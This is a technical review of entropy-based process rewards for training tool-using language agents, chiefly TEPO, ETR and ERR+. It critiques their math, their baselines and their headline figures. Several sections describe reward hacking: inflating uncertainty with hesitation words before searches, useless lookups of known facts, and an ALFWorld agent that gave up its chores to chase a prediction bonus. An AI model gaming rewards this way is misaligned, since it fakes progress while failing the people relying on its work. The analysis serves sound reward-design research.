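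Take only rollouts B and C, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and let rollout B search for the film, its budget and Lang's birth date in that order:

| Rollout | Search | Entropy afterwards | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Film | Falls | 1.5 | +1.03 |
| B | Budget | Rises | 1.0 | +0.29 |
| B | Lang's birth date | Falls | 1.5 | +1.03 |
| C | Film | Falls | 0 | −1.18 |
| C | Lang's birth date | Falls | 0 | −1.18 |

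The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.68. Plain GRPO would have given +1 to all of rollout B and −1 to all of rollout C. With TEPO-dense, the text before the budget search still gets some credit because the answer was right, but much less than the text before the two useful searches, which is the distinction a process reward is supposed to make.

Pooling the calls makes the five advantages add up to zero, as they would however many calls the failed rollouts contained. This partly addresses the negative credit seen in the 500-batch run, because the total over calls can't be negative. The total over tokens still can be if the segments in failed rollouts are longer.

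Li and colleagues don't state the value of $\alpha$ or which advantage they give the final segment, which contains the answer and has no call after it. The published record lists a paper and a checklist but no code attachment that could settle either point. The missing rule for the final segment matters for cases like rollout C, which failed because of a wrong subtraction after the last search. If the final segment gets no advantage, training penalizes the two good searches but not the subtraction that caused the failure. A natural choice would be to give the final segment the plain GRPO advantage computed from F1.

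### Why a wrong answer earns no bonus

Both formulas multiply by F1, so a tool call gets no reward if the rollout's final answer is completely wrong, regardless of how entropy changed. A rule that scales a step bonus by the correctness of the final answer is a correctness gate. If the bonus were added to F1 instead, a model could earn it with searches that make it confident in a wrong answer, which on hard questions would be much easier than finding the right one.

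Trainers have run into this problem with other step rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training agents, describes a model that raised its reward by getting worse at the task. Its trainers stopped this by making the bonuses for good behaviour conditional on F1. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to judge long answers with the help of tools, and gave it a tool-use reward only if its final judgment was correct. The model searched too much without this condition, and too little without any tool-use reward.

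*H$^2$R* (2026) compared three versions of a process reward for mathematics. Accuracy was 45.65% with a strict gate, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% with no gate. The share of wrong solutions that received a high process score rose from zero to 18.7% and then 34.2%. This rise is more convincing than the differences in accuracy. All three accuracies are multiples of 1/46, so the test set may have contained only 46 problems, and the strict gate's lead would then be two problems over the softer gate and three over no gate.

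A gate also means that the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, as with plain GRPO. *What Broke & Why* warns that this can stall training when F1 is close to zero almost everywhere. If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, all eight rollouts will fail in about two groups out of three.

The gate also depends on the outcome of the whole rollout, although TEPO-dense is meant to score individual calls. In the example above, the search for Lang's birth date gets +1.03 in rollout B and −1.18 in rollout C, although entropy fell after it both times. TEPO-dense can distinguish better calls from worse ones in a successful rollout, but in a failed one it treats them all alike, as plain GRPO does.

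When answers can be partly correct, the gate doesn't guarantee that calls in more accurate rollouts earn more. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a call that lowers entropy in a rollout with an F1 of 0.7 earns 1.05, more than the 1.0 earned by a call that raises entropy in a rollout with an F1 of 1.

### When every answer is right

If the group contains only rollout B, or several rollouts that all answered correctly, the gate is fully open for every call and the calls' rewards differ only in the entropy bonus. With rewards of 1.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the mean is 1.33 and the standard deviation 0.24, so the advantages are +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. The same search for the budget that was mildly encouraged before is now strongly discouraged.

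One might expect a smaller $\alpha$ to soften this, but it has no effect. Let $q$ be the share of calls in the group that lowered entropy. The mean reward is $1 + \alpha q$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. For an entropy-reducing call, the advantage is therefore

$$\frac{(1+\alpha) - (1+\alpha q)}{\alpha\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},$$

and for any other call it is $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. The $\alpha$ cancels. With rewards of 1.01, 1.00 and 1.01, the advantages would still be +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. (Trainers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so an extremely small $\alpha$ would eventually matter.)

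In a mixed group, lowering $\alpha$ weakens the bonus. In the example with rollouts B and C, the gap between entropy-reducing calls and the budget search falls from 0.74 at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 0.19 at $\alpha = 0.1$. In the all-correct group, the gap is 2.12 at both values. A trainer who chooses a small $\alpha$ out of caution therefore weakens the bonus in mixed groups, where correctness can balance it, but not in all-correct groups, where only the bonus differs.

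Under the formula, the rarer it is for a call not to lower entropy, the more negative the advantage such a call gets. If nine calls in ten lower entropy, the tenth gets an advantage of −3. If all of them do, every advantage is zero, because a factor shared by all calls doesn't change their relative rewards. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same for any bonus that multiplies the rewards of all correct rollouts in a group equally.

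All-correct groups are common. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, all eight rollouts will be correct in 43% of groups. Plain GRPO gets no training signal from these groups, but TEPO-dense does. This may be an advantage, depending on how often the sign of the entropy change is right for a single call. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation is harmful when rewards are noisy and close together, because it magnifies very small differences to about the size of large ones.

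The cancelling isn't specific to entropy. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives that when a bonus is added to a reward for agreeing with the majority answer, the bonus's weight cancels if all answer rewards in the group are equal, but generally doesn't if they differ. Wang's experiments in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) show most clearly how much damage the cancelling can do. An agent did household chores in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step it also predicted what it would observe next and received a bonus equal to a tenth of the change in its prediction score since the previous step. As in TEPO-dense, the trainer standardized rewards over the steps of all attempts at the same task.

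A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus ended with a success rate of 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without it. The model had drifted towards familiar situations, where it always predicted correctly without completing the chores. Reducing the bonus's weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference. When Wang kept the bonus but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the success rate recovered to 51.6%.

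The trouble in ALFWorld came mostly from groups in which every attempt failed, and the correctness gate in TEPO-dense stops such groups from causing it. All-correct groups are also less dangerous. In ALFWorld, losing successes led to more all-failed groups, which strengthened the bonus further. With TEPO-dense, a habit that damages accuracy turns all-correct groups into mixed ones, where F1 counts again. So a collapse to zero seems unlikely, and the more plausible risk is a steady push towards whatever lowers entropy without affecting the answer. Even a push in random directions can do harm, since success fell to 23.4% when Wang replaced the prediction bonus with random numbers of the same variance.

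The simplest remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, so that the advantages shrink along with $\alpha$, but this doesn't always work. In *GDPO* (2026), small models learned tool calling from one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, 0% of their outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO and 81% when the two rewards were normalized separately. Wang also tried normalizing the prediction bonus separately, but the success rate was 31.2%, well below that of the model without a bonus.

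### Potential-based shaping

A bonus for progress can teach an agent the wrong thing. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), use this case to introduce the standard solution.

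That solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The trainer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. They proved that adding this bonus never changes which policies are optimal, even if the potential is a bad estimate. They also proved a converse. Any other kind of bonus for transitions can make a worse policy look optimal in some environments.

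The proof is easiest to see with $\gamma = 1$. The bonuses over a whole episode are

$$\bigl(\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr) + \bigl(\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr) + \dots + \bigl(\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\bigr) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential differences along a trajectory form a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate terms cancel and only the final state's potential minus the initial state's remains. If the final state's potential is set to zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. A bicycle ridden in a circle gains potential halfway around and loses the same amount on the way back.

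A decrease in entropy seems a natural choice for such a bonus. If the potential is minus the segment entropy, the bonus for a call is $H(r_{k-1}) - H(r_k)$, and over $K$ calls the bonuses add up to $H(r_0) - H(r_K)$, the first entropy minus the last. *ETR* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about reasoning without tools and treats it as a defect, because a solution in which entropy declines smoothly gets the same total as one with repeated spikes if both start and end at the same entropy. To favour the smooth decline, *ETR* carries each change over into later steps with a decay factor of 0.9, which gives early decreases more weight. It gives the bonus only for correct answers.

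TEPO-dense pays for the sign of the change, and signs don't telescope. Suppose segment entropy goes back and forth between 0.40 and 0.26 nats over five calls:

| Call | Entropy before | Entropy after | Decrease | Bonus for a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 | +0.14 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.14 | No |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.26 | +0.14 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.14 | No |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | +0.14 | Yes |

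The decreases add up to 0.14, the same as the first call's decrease alone, but the agent receives the yes-or-no bonus three times. The bonus rewards every decrease without penalising increases, just as the bicycle's reward did not penalise moving away from the goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

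Standardizing limits the incentive to add calls, because the average call in a group gets an advantage of zero. However, a call that lowers entropy more reliably than average still gets a positive advantage each time. If the model reliably becomes more certain in the next segment after looking up a fact it already knows, TEPO-dense will encourage such lookups, provided the final answer is correct. TEPO-sparse rewards the share of calls that reduce entropy, so once that share is 1, more such calls add no reward.

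Rewarding the raw decrease would not by itself restore the guarantee, because the total $H(r_0) - H(r_K)$ is not a constant. The model writes both segments, so it can increase the total by starting out uncertain or by ending up confident, whether or not it is right. To meet the conditions of the theorem, a trainer would also have to subtract the entropy of the first segment from the reward and add the entropy of the last, so that the total was always zero. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that, for agents that work in turns, the potential must be zero at the end and the bonus must use the same discount as the reward.

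The theorem also concerns whole episodes, but TEPO-dense never adds up the rewards of an episode. Each segment gets the advantage of one call, so a later rise in entropy can't cancel an earlier fall. Standardizing can also cause training to fail. The bonus in ALFWorld was the difference between successive scores and could never total more than 0.1 over an episode, but the model still collapsed because the trainer standardized individual steps. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool call for the change in a score of the model's provisional answer. For similar reasons, it presents the theorem as an argument that this reward is sound, not as a guarantee.

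Segment entropy depends on the weights of the model being trained, so every update changes the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that a potential may change over time without breaking the guarantee. But *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard result no longer applies directly if the potential changes together with the policy, and recommends a fixed potential. A trainer could follow this advice by computing entropy with a frozen copy of the model, but would then have to run a second model over every rollout.

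### Uncertainty before the call

TEPO-dense credits a fall in entropy to the segment before the tool call. That segment also sets the baseline for measuring the fall, so a model can earn the bonus by being less certain before it searches.

Suppose the four segments of rollout B have these average entropies, in nats:

| | Before the film search | Before the budget search | Before the birth-date search | Final segment | Bonuses |
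|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 2 |
| More hesitant second segment | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 3 |

In the second version, the model writes a few more hesitation words, like "wait" and "however", before it looks up the budget. It makes the same searches, gets the same results and reaches the same answer. But entropy now falls from 0.36 to 0.33 after the budget search, and the search earns the full bonus. The raw decreases add up to 0.20 in both versions.

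The easiest way to collect every bonus is therefore to start with high entropy and lower it slightly after each call. TEPO-dense also doesn't directly reward a model for writing with more certainty after a result. The text after a result must have low entropy for the call to earn its bonus, but that text's own advantage depends on the next call, which is more likely to earn a bonus if the text has high entropy. TEPO-sparse creates the same incentive in a weaker form, because all segments share one advantage and none is rewarded separately for its own high entropy.

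The formulas create these incentives, but the model may not learn to act on them. Rewarding a segment for its high entropy tends instead to make it more predictable, because making a token more likely usually lowers the entropy at that position. Li and colleagues found larger average falls in entropy after both useful and poor calls once they had trained with either reward. The larger falls could come from higher entropy before the calls, lower entropy after them, or both. Reporting the average entropy before and after the calls separately would show which.

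## What training with entropy rewards has achieved

Li and colleagues tested TEPO-sparse and TEPO-dense in two settings, reasoning tasks and deep search. For the reasoning tasks, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B to use a Python interpreter and a search engine over a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles. The test had 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, plus 600 questions that require combining facts from several articles, 200 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

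All the trained models first learned to use the tools from 54,000 worked examples. Most then went through reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question. Li and colleagues compared their two rewards with plain GRPO and with two methods that use entropy to guide exploration, ARPO and its follow-up AEPO. They also included each model as released and after the worked examples alone. They evaluated every model five times, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. These are the averages over the five question sets:

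| Method | Qwen: accuracy (%) | Qwen: calls per question | Llama: accuracy (%) | Llama: calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 25.48 | 1.98 | 19.25 | 3.45 |
| Worked examples only | 37.20 | 3.98 | 31.74 | 5.42 |
| GRPO | 38.93 | 1.97 | 36.39 | 2.02 |
| ARPO | 37.92 | 1.67 | 37.37 | 1.79 |
| AEPO | 37.90 | 2.96 | – | – |
| TEPO-sparse | 37.77 | 1.64 | 36.43 | 1.66 |
| TEPO-dense | 42.39 | 3.99 | 39.01 | 3.60 |

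TEPO-sparse made the fewest tool calls with both models. TEPO-dense was the most accurate, but it made about twice as many tool calls as GRPO.

### The headline figures

According to the abstract, one reward reduces tool calls by 72.07% compared with the average of the baselines, and the other improves performance by 22.27%. Readers would probably misinterpret both figures, which Li and colleagues kept in the version published at ACL in July 2026.

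The Qwen baselines averaged 2.51 calls per question. A 72% reduction would leave 0.70, but the model trained with TEPO-sparse made 1.64. The published figure comes from dividing by the smaller number instead of the larger one:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2.512}{1.64} + \frac{3.170}{1.66}\right) - 1 = 0.7207.$$

On average, the baselines made 72% more tool calls than TEPO-sparse. Expressed as a reduction, TEPO-sparse made 35% fewer calls than the baseline average with Qwen and 48% fewer with Llama. Much of this difference comes from the models trained only on worked examples, which called tools far more often than the other baselines. TEPO-sparse made 17% fewer calls than GRPO with Qwen and 18% fewer with Llama. Compared with ARPO, it made 2% fewer with Qwen and 7% fewer with Llama.

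The reduction in searches relative to GRPO is still useful if every search takes time and money. Llama's accuracy stayed the same, while Qwen's was 1.2 points lower. The formula should also produce this reduction, since TEPO-sparse favours short rollouts whether or not entropy reflects the quality of a call. Rollouts without any calls get their F1 score, so a model that can answer unaided gains nothing by searching.

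The 22.27% is a relative gain, also averaged over the two models. TEPO-dense scored 19.5% above the baseline average with Qwen and 25.1% above it with Llama. The averages include the models as released, which had no training in this kind of tool use. Compared with the reinforcement-learning baselines alone, the relative gains are 10.8% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama. TEPO-dense beat the best baseline by 3.5 percentage points with Qwen and 1.6 with Llama.

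### Where the accuracy gain comes from

The average gives each question set the same weight, although the AIME sets have 30 problems each and the others have 200. This matters a great deal for Qwen's lead over GRPO:

| Question set | Questions | GRPO (%) | TEPO-dense (%) | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 23.33 | 30.67 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 20.00 | 30.00 | +3.0 |
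| HotpotQA | 200 | 60.30 | 62.10 | +3.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 200 | 59.30 | 57.00 | −4.6 |
| MuSiQue | 200 | 31.70 | 32.20 | +1.0 |

TEPO-dense's lead over GRPO comes entirely from solving about five more of the 60 AIME problems. Their differences on the 600 search questions cancel out exactly. If all 660 questions had equal weight, TEPO-dense would score 48.6% and GRPO 47.8%.

A gain of five problems may still be a real improvement. TEPO-dense gained on both AIME sets, by more than its standard deviations across evaluations of 4.4 and 3.7 points. But repeating an evaluation only measures how much one trained model's sampled answers vary. Li and colleagues don't mention repeating the training, so we can't tell how much the results would differ with another random seed. With 60 problems and a success rate near 30%, the choice of problems also adds a standard error of about 6 points, although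 part of it cancels when two methods are tested on the same problems.

With Llama, the best baseline was ARPO, and TEPO-dense beat it by about 12 of the 600 search questions but by less than one AIME problem. Eight of the 12 came from MuSiQue, where TEPO-dense had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, or nearly six questions. The reward therefore helped mostly in search with Llama, whereas it helped in mathematics with the other model. It may help a little everywhere, or much of this pattern may be noise.

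The extra tool calls could also explain the gain in accuracy. GRPO halved Qwen's calls from their level after the worked examples, whereas TEPO-dense left them almost unchanged. If GRPO discourages calls too strongly, as in the run with negative credit in 404 of 500 batches, any method that stops this might improve accuracy. TEPO-dense pools the calls, which partly corrects the problem even without an entropy bonus.

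Setting $\alpha$ to zero would test this explanation directly, because it removes the bonus and keeps everything else the same. Giving the same bonus to randomly chosen calls would be another good control. Li and colleagues report neither experiment, so their results compare whole training methods and don't isolate the contribution of entropy.

TEPO-sparse and TEPO-dense also scored higher than search agents from other teams, all built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When only answers that exactly matched the reference counted as correct, TEPO-sparse averaged 38.83% on the three search sets and TEPO-dense 38.70%. The best of the other agents, trained with a step-wise method called StepSearch, reached 32.60%. OTC, a method designed to reduce tool calls, made fewer calls than TEPO-sparse but reached at most 29.93%.

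Almost all of TEPO-sparse's lead over StepSearch comes from 2WikiMultihopQA, where it was 17.5 points ahead. On MuSiQue it was 3.0 points behind. In the main experiment, worked examples alone raised Qwen's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 38.5% to 56.2%, and TEPO-sparse added only 1.3 points. The lead is therefore probably due more to the worked examples than to the entropy reward.

### Deep search, larger models and related methods

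For deep search, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions. They tested it on 200 questions from WebWalker, a benchmark for finding information on websites, 500 from Humanity's Last Exam and 103 from GAIA:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 9.06 | 5.65 |
| GRPO | 9.43 | 1.77 |
| ARPO | 9.48 | 4.63 |
| AEPO | 9.69 | 3.21 |
| TEPO-sparse | 9.66 | 1.23 |
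| TEPO-dense | 9.87 | 1.84 |

The accuracies of the five reinforcement-learning methods are within 0.44 points of each other, while GRPO's score on GAIA alone had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across evaluations. AEPO was slightly ahead of TEPO-dense on WebWalker and Humanity's Last Exam, and TEPO-dense was ahead by one question on GAIA. These differences are too small to show which method is more accurate. The reduction in tool calls is clearer, with TEPO-sparse making 31% fewer than GRPO.

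On deep search, TEPO-dense made about as many calls as GRPO, and its accuracy advantage almost disappeared. This fits the idea that its lead on the reasoning tasks came from keeping more tool calls. But deep search is a poor test of that idea, because the main runs searched the same fixed collection of Wikipedia articles, which may not contain the answers, and all methods failed on about nine questions in ten. Li and colleagues repeated the GAIA test with the Bing search engine and again found that TEPO-sparse made fewer calls and TEPO-dense answered more accurately.

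They also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with model size under both rewards, though less clearly on Humanity's Last Exam. The number of tool calls stayed fairly stable. Larger models usually do better whatever the reward, so this mainly indicates that the method still works at 14 billion parameters. They say they stopped there because their computing resources were limited. As of early December 2026, no independent team seems to have published a replication or a test on a larger model.

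The closest relative is a method by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*. During training, they insert reasoning steps from another agent's successful attempts into about half of the later steps of some rollouts. They then reward a fall in entropy after the insertion. If $H_{\text{before}}$ and $H_{\text{after}}$ are the average entropies of the steps on either side, the reward is

$$H_{\text{before}} \cdot \tanh\!\left(2\,\frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{before}}}\right).$$

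Unlike TEPO, this formula accounts for the size of the fall in entropy. It also gives a larger reward for the same relative fall if the model was more uncertain beforehand, because Zhang and colleagues want help to arrive when the model needs it. They report an average gain of 5.0% on fourteen datasets, but this is for the complete method, in which the model also reads another agent's good steps. Reading those steps could help considerably without any entropy reward.

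Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also report gains, but with a method that has nearly the opposite aim. It enlarges the advantages of the most uncertain tokens after a tool result to encourage exploration there, and scores improved on seven mathematics benchmarks at three model sizes. The method also filters out uninformative rollouts, so these gains, too, can't be attributed to entropy alone. Still, if scores can improve with either approach, an improvement is weak evidence that entropy should fall after a tool call.

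### ETR: falling entropy from step to step

Two other methods reward falling entropy in models that reason at length without tools. Both aim to shorten the reasoning as well as improve accuracy. In ETR, the earlier of the two, Xiong and colleagues split the reasoning into steps at blank lines and compute the fall $D_t$ in average entropy from each step to the next. They add up the falls with a decay factor of 0.9:

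$$S_t = 0.9\,S_{t-1} + D_t, \qquad B = \sum_{t=2}^{T} S_t = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{1 - 0.9^{\,T-t+1}}{0.1}\, D_t.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $S_1 = 0$. In a ten-step solution, a fall at the second step counts 6.1 times as much as the same fall at the last step. The reward is 1 plus a multiple of $B$ for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

Xiong and colleagues trained models on 7,000 mathematics problems and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 58.1% to 68.0%, and its responses shrank by 67%, from about 8,500 tokens to 2,800. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 62.5% to 71.7%, with responses 56% shorter. ETR also shortened answers to programming problems, which were not in the training data.

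ETR's 9.9-point gain is measured against the model before any reinforcement learning. There is no run with plain GRPO, so part of the gain probably came from rewarding correct answers. O1-Pruner, which penalizes long responses and doesn't use entropy, reached 66.9% on the same 7-billion-parameter model with 4,800 tokens. PEAR, which penalizes high entropy throughout the reasoning, was more accurate than ETR, reaching 69.8% with 5,100 tokens. ETR does unusually well at keeping roughly the same accuracy with much shorter responses.

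The trend in entropy seems to contribute to this. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded the plain sum of the falls instead of $B$, so that only the first and last entropies counted, average accuracy was 63.4% and responses stayed long, averaging 10,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond instead of 2,500. When they removed the reward for correctness, average accuracy fell to 49.2%, well below where it had started, and responses on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond shrank to about 700 tokens.

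Accuracy varied widely with the decay factor. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it was 40.0% with a factor of 0.5, 26.7% with 0.8, 56.7% with 0.9 and 46.7% with 0.99. The difference between 0.8 and 0.9 is nine problems. Such jumps suggest a lot of noise. Xiong and colleagues also compared the factors on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, which tends to inflate the results for the chosen setting.

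### ERR+: falling entropy from token to token

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, reward falls between neighbouring tokens. They start from the observation that entropy declines more sharply over the course of correct solutions than of incorrect ones. Their score adds up all falls in the reasoning, ignores all rises, and divides by the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens $T$:

$$\mathrm{ERR} = \frac{1}{\log(T+1)} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max\bigl(H_{t-1} - H_t - 0.01,\; 0\bigr).$$

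A correct answer earns $1 + 0.3 \cdot \mathrm{ERR}$, capped at 1.5. A wrong answer earns 0.1 with no bonus. A second training phase replaces the entropy bonus with a reward for correct answers that are shorter than the others for the same question.

Jiang and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on grade-school word problems and tested them on five benchmarks. These are the results for the smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

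| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 6,818 |
| GRPO | 64.2 | 7,240 |
| Entropy phase only | 66.8 | 6,625 |
| Length phase only | 62.9 | 5,465 |
| Both phases at once | 62.6 | 6,459 |
| One phase after the other (ERR+) | 68.4 | 5,450 |

Unlike ETR, this experiment includes a run with plain GRPO. The entropy phase alone scored 2.6 points higher than GRPO, but most of the shortening came from the second phase, which doesn't use entropy. The largest gain over GRPO on a big test set was 6.4 points on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions outside the training domain. The other three models gained 2.3 to 3.1 points over GRPO on average. Nearly all of Qwen3-4B's gain comes from solving two more AIME problems and two more of the 40 AMC 2023 problems.

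The 68.4% is from the best of four training runs, for which Jiang and colleagues report a mean of 66.10% and a standard deviation of 0.61 points. These figures cannot all be right if they describe the same runs. One of four values can lie at most 1.5 sample standard deviations from their mean, so the best run could have reached at most about 67.0%. The average length has the same problem, since 5,450 tokens is four standard deviations below the stated mean of 5,794. Using the mean accuracy instead of the best run's reduces the lead over GRPO's 64.2% from 4.2 points to 1.9, although GRPO's figure may also be from a best run. Jiang and colleagues report that the advantage over the other methods remained statistically significant across runs.

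Before training, the entropy falls in the model's average solution to a grade-school problem were already more than enough to reach the cap on the bonus. A correct answer reaches the maximum of 1.5 when ERR is 1.67, which takes falls totaling about 13 nats over 2,000 reasoning tokens. The model's solutions were about that long and contained 6.5 falls per 100 tokens of more than 0.5 nats each. That makes 130 large falls totaling at least 65 nats, five times the amount needed to reach the cap.

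If so, nearly all correct answers earn exactly 1.5, regardless of their entropy. GRPO only compares rewards within a group, so rewards of 1.5 for correct answers and 0.1 for wrong ones produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. As the formula defines it, the first phase would then be almost identical to plain GRPO. Either the training code used a different formula, or the improvement has another cause. Jiang and colleagues have released their code, which could show whether the formula was different.

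They checked whether the model had learned to collect bonuses by making its entropy go up and down, which a reward for falls alone would encourage. They compared the total rise in entropy with the total fall and found a ratio of about 1.0 throughout. But this ratio has to be close to 1 in any long response, whether or not the model has learned to collect bonuses this way, because the total rise minus the total fall equals the last token's entropy minus the first's. That difference is a few nats at most, while the totals run to hundreds.

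Jiang and colleagues' other test counted how often entropy changed direction. The number of changes per response fell from 1,013 with GRPO to 683 after the entropy phase and 610 after both phases. Responses also shortened, from 2,281 tokens to 1,612 and 1,324, so the rate was 44, 42 and 46 changes per 100 tokens. There is no sign of a large increase, but the decrease in the count, which Jiang and colleagues cite as reassurance, comes from the shorter responses.

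Results with ETR are another reason for caution about single tokens. When Xiong and colleagues measured entropy changes from token to token instead of step to step, training lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 56.3% and shortened responses to 1,500 tokens. They concluded that changes between tokens mostly reflect word choice. ERR+ was also sensitive to its exact formula. Dividing by $T$ instead of $\log T$ lowered average accuracy from 68.4% to 48.6%, about 14 points lower than without training.

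### A setting where no step reward helped

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried entropy-based step rewards without success. They trained three Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two sets of artificial problems. One set gives price comparisons between restaurant dishes and asks for the price of one dish, which takes a chain of 5 to 14 equations to work out. The other asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules. In about half of the problems, a necessary piece of information is missing or changed, and the model should answer "Unknown" or "No".

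Liu and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the reasoning into steps and of combining step rewards with the reward for the final answer. Step rewards based on entropy gave no meaningful learning signal with any model on either set. They describe this in a short appendix without accuracy figures or their entropy formulas, so readers can't tell how close their rewards were to ETR or TEPO-dense.

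Their other step rewards also failed, including scores from a language-model judge and, for the price problems, automatic checks of the intermediate values. A reward that checks whether each computed price is correct should be much more informative than entropy, so the failure probably had more to do with the problems than with the signal. With plain GRPO, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every price question, which is right half the time. An entropy bonus for correct answers could strengthen this behavior, because a model can write "Unknown" with high confidence.

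Adding a complete correct solution to each group of rollouts did help. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then solved 99.3% of the price problems, compared with 50.0% under plain GRPO. TEPO, ETR and ERR+ all started from models that already solved a fair share of their training problems, so the bonus was only needed to select among correct solutions that the models could find by themselves.

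## Useful tool calls that raise entropy

Rewarding entropy decreases relies on the assumption that useful information makes a model less uncertain about the answer. This is true on average, under conditions that statisticians worked out in the 1950s. But a single piece of evidence can raise uncertainty, and sometimes that evidence is what keeps the model from giving a wrong answer.

### Expected and realized information gain

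In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring how informative an experiment is by how much it reduces entropy. Gureckis (2021), in *A Note About Negative Information*, explains that researchers use the term "information gain" for two different quantities. If $\theta$ is the unknown and $d$ is the result, the realized gain is $H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d)$. The expected gain is its average over all possible results:

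$$\sum_d p(d)\,\bigl[H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d)\bigr] \;\ge\; 0.$$

Lindley proved that the expected gain is never negative, but he pointed out that the realized gain can be negative, because a surprising result may leave us less sure than before.

Suppose an agent has to say which of two sisters, Anna or Clara, wrote a novel. The model gives Anna a probability of 0.9 and Clara 0.1, so the entropy is 0.325 nats. It runs a search that may return a document naming Clara. The probability of such a document is 0.8 if Clara wrote the novel and 0.1 if Anna did, since some pages are wrong. The overall chance of seeing it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, and Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

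| Search result | Chance | Anna / Clara afterwards | Entropy | Entropy change | Shift in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document naming Clara | 0.17 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.69 | +0.37 | 0.45 |
| No such document | 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| *Average* | | | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.11 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones, which measures how far they moved. Its average equals the average fall in entropy, so the search is equally informative by either measure, but the two differ for individual results. Finding the document that names Clara moves the probabilities ten times as far as not finding it, but it raises entropy, so the search gets no bonus.

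Neither result changes the answer yet, because Anna is still slightly ahead. The document is valuable because it makes a second search worthwhile. If a second, independent search has the same probabilities, the agent will answer "Clara" only if both searches name her, and its chance of being right rises from 90% to 95.5%. All the improvement comes from rollouts in which entropy rose after the first search, because if that search finds nothing against Anna, no second result can change the answer.

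When both searches name Clara, her probability rises from 0.10 to 0.47 to 0.88, and entropy goes from 0.325 to 0.69 to 0.37 nats. The model's answer is now much more likely to be right, but entropy is slightly higher than it was at the start, so even a reward for the total decrease in entropy would be slightly negative.

A reward for the sign of the change favours searches that are likely to lower entropy, even by very little. The agent could instead look up something it already knows, so that entropy always falls slightly, and then answer "Anna". Under TEPO-dense, the expected reward for this call is $0.9\,(1+\alpha)$. For the first of the two real searches, it is $0.955 + 0.81\,\alpha$, because in 81% of cases entropy falls and the final answer is right. The useless lookup earns more if $\alpha$ is above 0.61. In groups where every answer is correct, it has the advantage at any $\alpha$,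 because $\alpha$ cancels.

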